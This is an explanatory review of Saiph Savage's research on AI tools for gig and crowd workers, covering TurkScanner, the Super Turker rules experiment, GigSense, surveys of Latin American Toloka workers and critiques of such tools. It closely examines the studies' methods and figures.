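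Her CAREER Award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, pays for the design of AI tools for gig workers "and especially their collective action". Savage planned to do the research through Northeastern's campuses. She was already teaching rural workers about AI with the Vancouver campus and working with UNAM to reach people in Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America. Northeastern Global News does not give the award's date or amount.

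### Finding better-paid tasks

Savage's earlier tools dealt with a narrower problem. MTurk workers could see what a HIT paid but not how long it would take, so they had to guess the hourly wage. Some browser tools showed averages from people who had already done a task, but these didn't help with new tasks. In *TurkScanner*, Saito, Chiang and colleagues (2019) tried to predict the hourly wage of HITs that nobody had done yet.

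They collected 9,155 records of completed HITs from 84 workers over ten days in October 2018, and kept 7,608 after removing spam and other unreliable data. A browser extension timed each HIT in three ways, and the worker chose the most accurate time or entered a different one. The researchers then trained a model to estimate working time from 148 features, including the reward, the number of words on the page and other workers' reviews of the requester. They divided the reward by the estimated time to get the hourly wage. They always tested the model on workers whose records were not in the training data.

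The model predicted the wage to within 75% for 69.6% of the HITs. This is a loose standard, since any estimate from $1 to $7 would pass for a HIT that actually paid $4 an hour. The model also underestimated many of the HITs that paid more than about $15 an hour, which workers would most like to find. Nearly 900 HITs took less than 15 seconds, but the model almost never predicted a time that short. Saito and colleagues left it to later research to find out whether such estimates would help workers choose better tasks.

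Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, did measure wages. They took a strategy from "Super Turkers", people who had done more than 10,000 HITs and earned more than the US minimum wage. From the answers of 68 of them, the researchers extracted a short sequence of steps that many had in common:

1. Work only for requesters who pay more than $8.29 an hour according to TurkerView, a tool that collects workers' reviews of requesters.
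2. If TurkerView has no figure, work only for requesters who score above 3.69 out of 5 for fairness on Turkopticon, a similar tool.
3. If neither tool has any information, do only HITs that pay more than 23 cents.

The researchers recruited 100 novices, who had each done fewer than 500 HITs, and randomly divided them into two groups of 50. Everyone worked as usual for six days. For the next six days, the researchers instructed one group to follow the rules, while the control group carried on as before. They paid the first group a bonus of 10 cents for each HIT that fit the rules, but did not count the bonus as part of the wages.

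| Group | Workers analyzed | Median hourly wage, before and after | Mean hourly wage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules | 21 | $2.16, $1.93 | $1.95, $2.20 |
| Control | 11 | $1.55, $1.19 | $3.00, $1.17 |

The change in wages differed significantly between the groups, but mainly because the control group's wages fell. The novices who followed the rules did not earn significantly more than before. Their mean wage rose by 25 cents, while their median wage fell by 23 cents. Savage and colleagues suspect that MTurk had fewer tasks for novices in the second week, since people spent longer searching. If so, the rules may have protected novices' wages from the shortage. The researchers' conclusion that the rules increased novices' income is stronger than these numbers support.

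Even the protective effect is uncertain, because the comparison includes only 32 of the 100 novices. Before the second stage began, 32 people in the control group and 19 in the other group uninstalled the plugin. The researchers then dropped 12 people who had never followed the rules and seven in the control group who already worked that way. These exclusions lose much of the benefit of random assignment. People who follow instructions may differ from people who don't, and the seven may have been among the better earners in the control group. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since these exclusions would leave 19 people who followed the rules, not 21.

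The evidence that the rules pick out better HITs is stronger. Among the 9,503 HITs that novices submitted, those that fit the rules paid a median of $4.12 an hour, counting the time spent searching for them, compared with $2.13 for the rest.

### Tools for watching platforms and solving shared problems

Savage's later tools are meant for groups of workers. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researcher creates AI tools that help gig workers solve problems* describes three of them. GigSousveillance lets workers collect data about their jobs and measure how widespread a problem is. GigSense helps them understand their problems and come up with solutions, and GigAction guides them in carrying out the solutions.

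"Sousveillance" is the monitoring of people in power by the people under them. De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, interviewed 16 people who found work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers such as writers and programmers. None knew the word, but all already did it in some form, such as looking up clients online or reading other workers' reviews. Nine said it helped them avoid scams.

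The researchers then showed each person mock-ups of three tools: a tracker for unpaid work, a dashboard for reviewing clients, and an app with health suggestions. Several people wanted to track their time. But one expected to get depressed seeing so much unpaid work, and another said the tracker could feel "condescending" because well-paid gigs are hard to find anyway.

Many also worried that clients would take monitoring as a sign of distrust, and some had signed contracts that restricted it. De Los Santos and colleagues therefore recommend that designers prioritize clients' consent and comfort as well as workers' needs. This would probably make the tools safer to use, but it would also give clients some control over how closely workers can watch them. The study used mock-ups, so it has no results on pay.

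Imteyaz, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2024) built and tested GigSense, a tool that collects gig workers' complaints from Reddit and from app-store reviews of three stars or fewer. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, sorts the complaints into categories, such as payment or scams, and summarizes them. Workers can view a chart of the categories or read the original posts, then discuss a problem and draft a solution together. They can also ask the AI for suggestions. GigSense places these below the workers' own ideas and warns that the AI's suggestions may contain errors.

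The researchers recruited 24 Upwork workers and randomly assigned 12 to GigSense. The other 12 saw the same complaints in a plain list ranked by votes. The list imitated We Are Dynamo, a defunct site where MTurk workers proposed campaigns. Both groups had to summarize problems and suggest solutions.

GigSense users finished in a median of 170 seconds and proposed a median of ten solutions, compared with 779 seconds and six solutions for the control group. Three raters scored the feasibility of each solution on a seven-point scale, and the median was 7 for GigSense and 3 for the control group. Imteyaz and colleagues call that difference statistically significant but report a p-value of 0.248, which would not be significant. The p-value is probably a misprint, because the gap is so large.

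A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the raters were scoring people's own ideas or the AI's. People who identified ten problems and proposed ten solutions in under three minutes probably took many of them from the AI. Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should separate the effect of the language model from that of the interface. The list may also have been a weak comparison, since its median usability score was 14 out of 100. The test ended once people had proposed solutions, so it did not measure any effect on pay or organizing. Northeastern University gives no results for GigAction.

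### Crowd workers in Latin America and the Caribbean

For *La Independiente*, Savage, Chávez and their colleagues surveyed 55 women from Latin America and the Caribbean who did data work on the platform Toloka. The survey covered their personal goals, professional values and hardships. The team also held design sessions with workers, and built a platform and two browser plugins. The A+ Alliance's *Prototype* presents the project as a way to make AI crowd work "more feminist and fair", partly by giving workers access to each other's knowledge. Because the project is a prototype, it is better evidence of what the women wanted than of any effect on their pay or ability to organize.

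A later survey included men. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) put 73 questions to 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries. Half were women, 36% lived in Venezuela and 24% in Brazil. Many took pride in the work and said their families respected it, especially once it brought in money.

Almost three quarters agreed that crowd work had helped them become financially independent. But they earned less than $10 a day on average, and 90% worked on Toloka only once or twice a week. For many, independence may have meant having some money of their own. One person was glad to buy things without asking anyone for money, and a housewife hoped that Toloka would help her become independent one day.

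The respondents were ambivalent about working together. Williams and colleagues report that 64% wanted more contact with other workers, although their figures for women (66%) and men (50%) would average 58%. Only 22% had used technology to contact other workers, and some saw them as foreigners who just wanted quick money. The researchers attribute this ambivalence to the platform rewarding competition, which is plausible, but they didn't compare Toloka with a platform that works differently.

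Most respondents also thought that gender made no difference to their work, and they resisted tools designed for one gender, which complicates the case for La Independiente. Their views aren't evidence that pay was equal, however, because workers can't easily see what others earn, and MTurk did have a gender wage gap.

The sample probably leans toward better-off workers. The researchers offered the survey only in Spanish and English, though most Brazilians speak Portuguese, and every respondent knew English. Respondents' answers about their homes and possessions suggest that most were middle class. By contrast, most of the Venezuelans in Tubaro and colleagues' survey depended on data work. The average ratings also need some caution, because Williams and colleagues describe their five-point scale in two incompatible ways.

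### Freelancers and generative AI

Savage has also recently studied freelancers whose jobs AI may change. For *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz and Savage (2026) surveyed and interviewed freelancers about how they use tools such as ChatGPT to learn. The freelancers increasingly used these tools to plan their learning and explore new skills, but not as their main resource. The answers were inconsistent, often missed the context of the job and took time to check, adding to the freelancers' unpaid work. Imteyaz and Savage describe a shift from "learning as growth to learning as survival", in which people focus on skills they need right away.

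Savage also wrote a practical guide for freelancers, gig workers and contractors, *AI for Gig Workers* (Wiley, 2026), with the journalist Pamela Cerdeira and Liliana Savage. The Civic AI Lab's *AI for Gig Workers* page lists chapters on writing prompts, choosing tools, automating unpaid paperwork and setting rates. Readers can do exercises to earn digital badges to show clients. According to Millar, in *How freelance workers can turn AI from a job threat*, Savage wants to help freelancers use the new tools critically and compete in a changing market. The book helps freelancers individually, for example to set a better rate, while GigSense is meant to help workers push for better conditions together.

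### Policy roles and recognition

Savage serves as an expert for Mexico's federal government in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental organization. She told Northeastern Global News that the partnership's experts were studying how people use AI around the world, and that this gave her access to workers in many countries. In the United States, her Northeastern colleague Seth Harris has put her team in touch with national worker organizations.

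Savage's biography also lists the International Panel on the Information Environment, a global body of scientists. It says she has advised Mexican and US lawmakers and been recognized by UNESCO and Forbes Mexico. The best-documented result of her policy work is the 2023 congressional letter to AI companies. The letter is evidence that lawmakers used her research, but not that they acted on her advice, and it didn't change any rules.

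### Whether tools can change the platforms

Critics object that such tools may help people cope with a platform while leaving its power intact. Qin and Cheon (2026) make a general argument of this kind about HCI in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*. They write that HCI researchers have closely studied how workers coordinate with one another, but have paid much less attention to the relationship between workers and the companies that profit from them. Their theory, which comes from Marx, holds that companies exploit workers by keeping part of the value they produce, so exploitation can continue even when pay and conditions are good. In this theory, making workers more productive doesn't end exploitation, and across a whole economy it can push wages down.

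Qin and Cheon also discuss the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied a machine shop where workers treated their quotas as a game. They enjoyed beating the quotas, and in doing so went along with the system that exploited them. The Super Turker rules are open to a similar criticism, since they teach novices to play the market better without changing how it works.

The rules also do not create any well-paid HITs. In *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2023) analyzed 26 Reddit threads in which MTurk workers discussed journalists and news coverage. Some workers wanted no publicity because newcomers would compete with them for a limited supply of tasks. If every novice followed the Super Turker rules, they would compete for the same HITs and might lose the advantage. But requesters who paid badly might have to raise their rates if enough workers refused their tasks. An experiment with 50 novices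 in each group was too small to show either effect. MTurk has now closed, so workers can no longer use the rules or TurkScanner there.

Savage replies that the newer tools are for collective action. She told Northeastern University that they help workers identify "what things should they aim to bargain for with the companies". Data can help by showing that many people have the same problem. De Los Santos and colleagues cite Amazon employees who investigated how the company monitored them. Shortly afterward, Minnesota required large companies to disclose work quotas and the speed metrics they use to judge workers. Those employees shared an employer, whereas gig workers rarely meet and often depend on the goodwill of individual clients, which De Los Santos and colleagues recognize as an obstacle.

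Imteyaz and colleagues also consider whether GigSense encourages "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can quickly fix complicated problems. They answer that workers can use GigSense to examine a problem in depth, and that looking for solutions gives people a sense of agency. This is a fair response to the charge of superficiality, but it doesn't address platforms' power to ignore even an excellent proposal.

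The tools may also represent some workers better than others. Many of the people in Du and Lease's threads resented stories that portrayed them as exploited and feared these would drive requesters away. One said most high earners didn't bother with the forum. GigSense draws on Reddit posts and bad reviews, so it is likely to miss workers who are fairly satisfied. That may be reasonable in a tool for finding problems, but it makes GigSense a poor guide to what workers as a whole would support.

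Qin and Cheon point to an older alternative from the 1970s and 1980s, when Scandinavian researchers designed workplace systems with trade unions and emphasized workplace democracy and skills. Savage's contacts with worker organizations could lead to something similar. A trial in which members of one of these organizations used the tools in an actual negotiation would test her reply much better than an experiment with individual Upwork freelancers.
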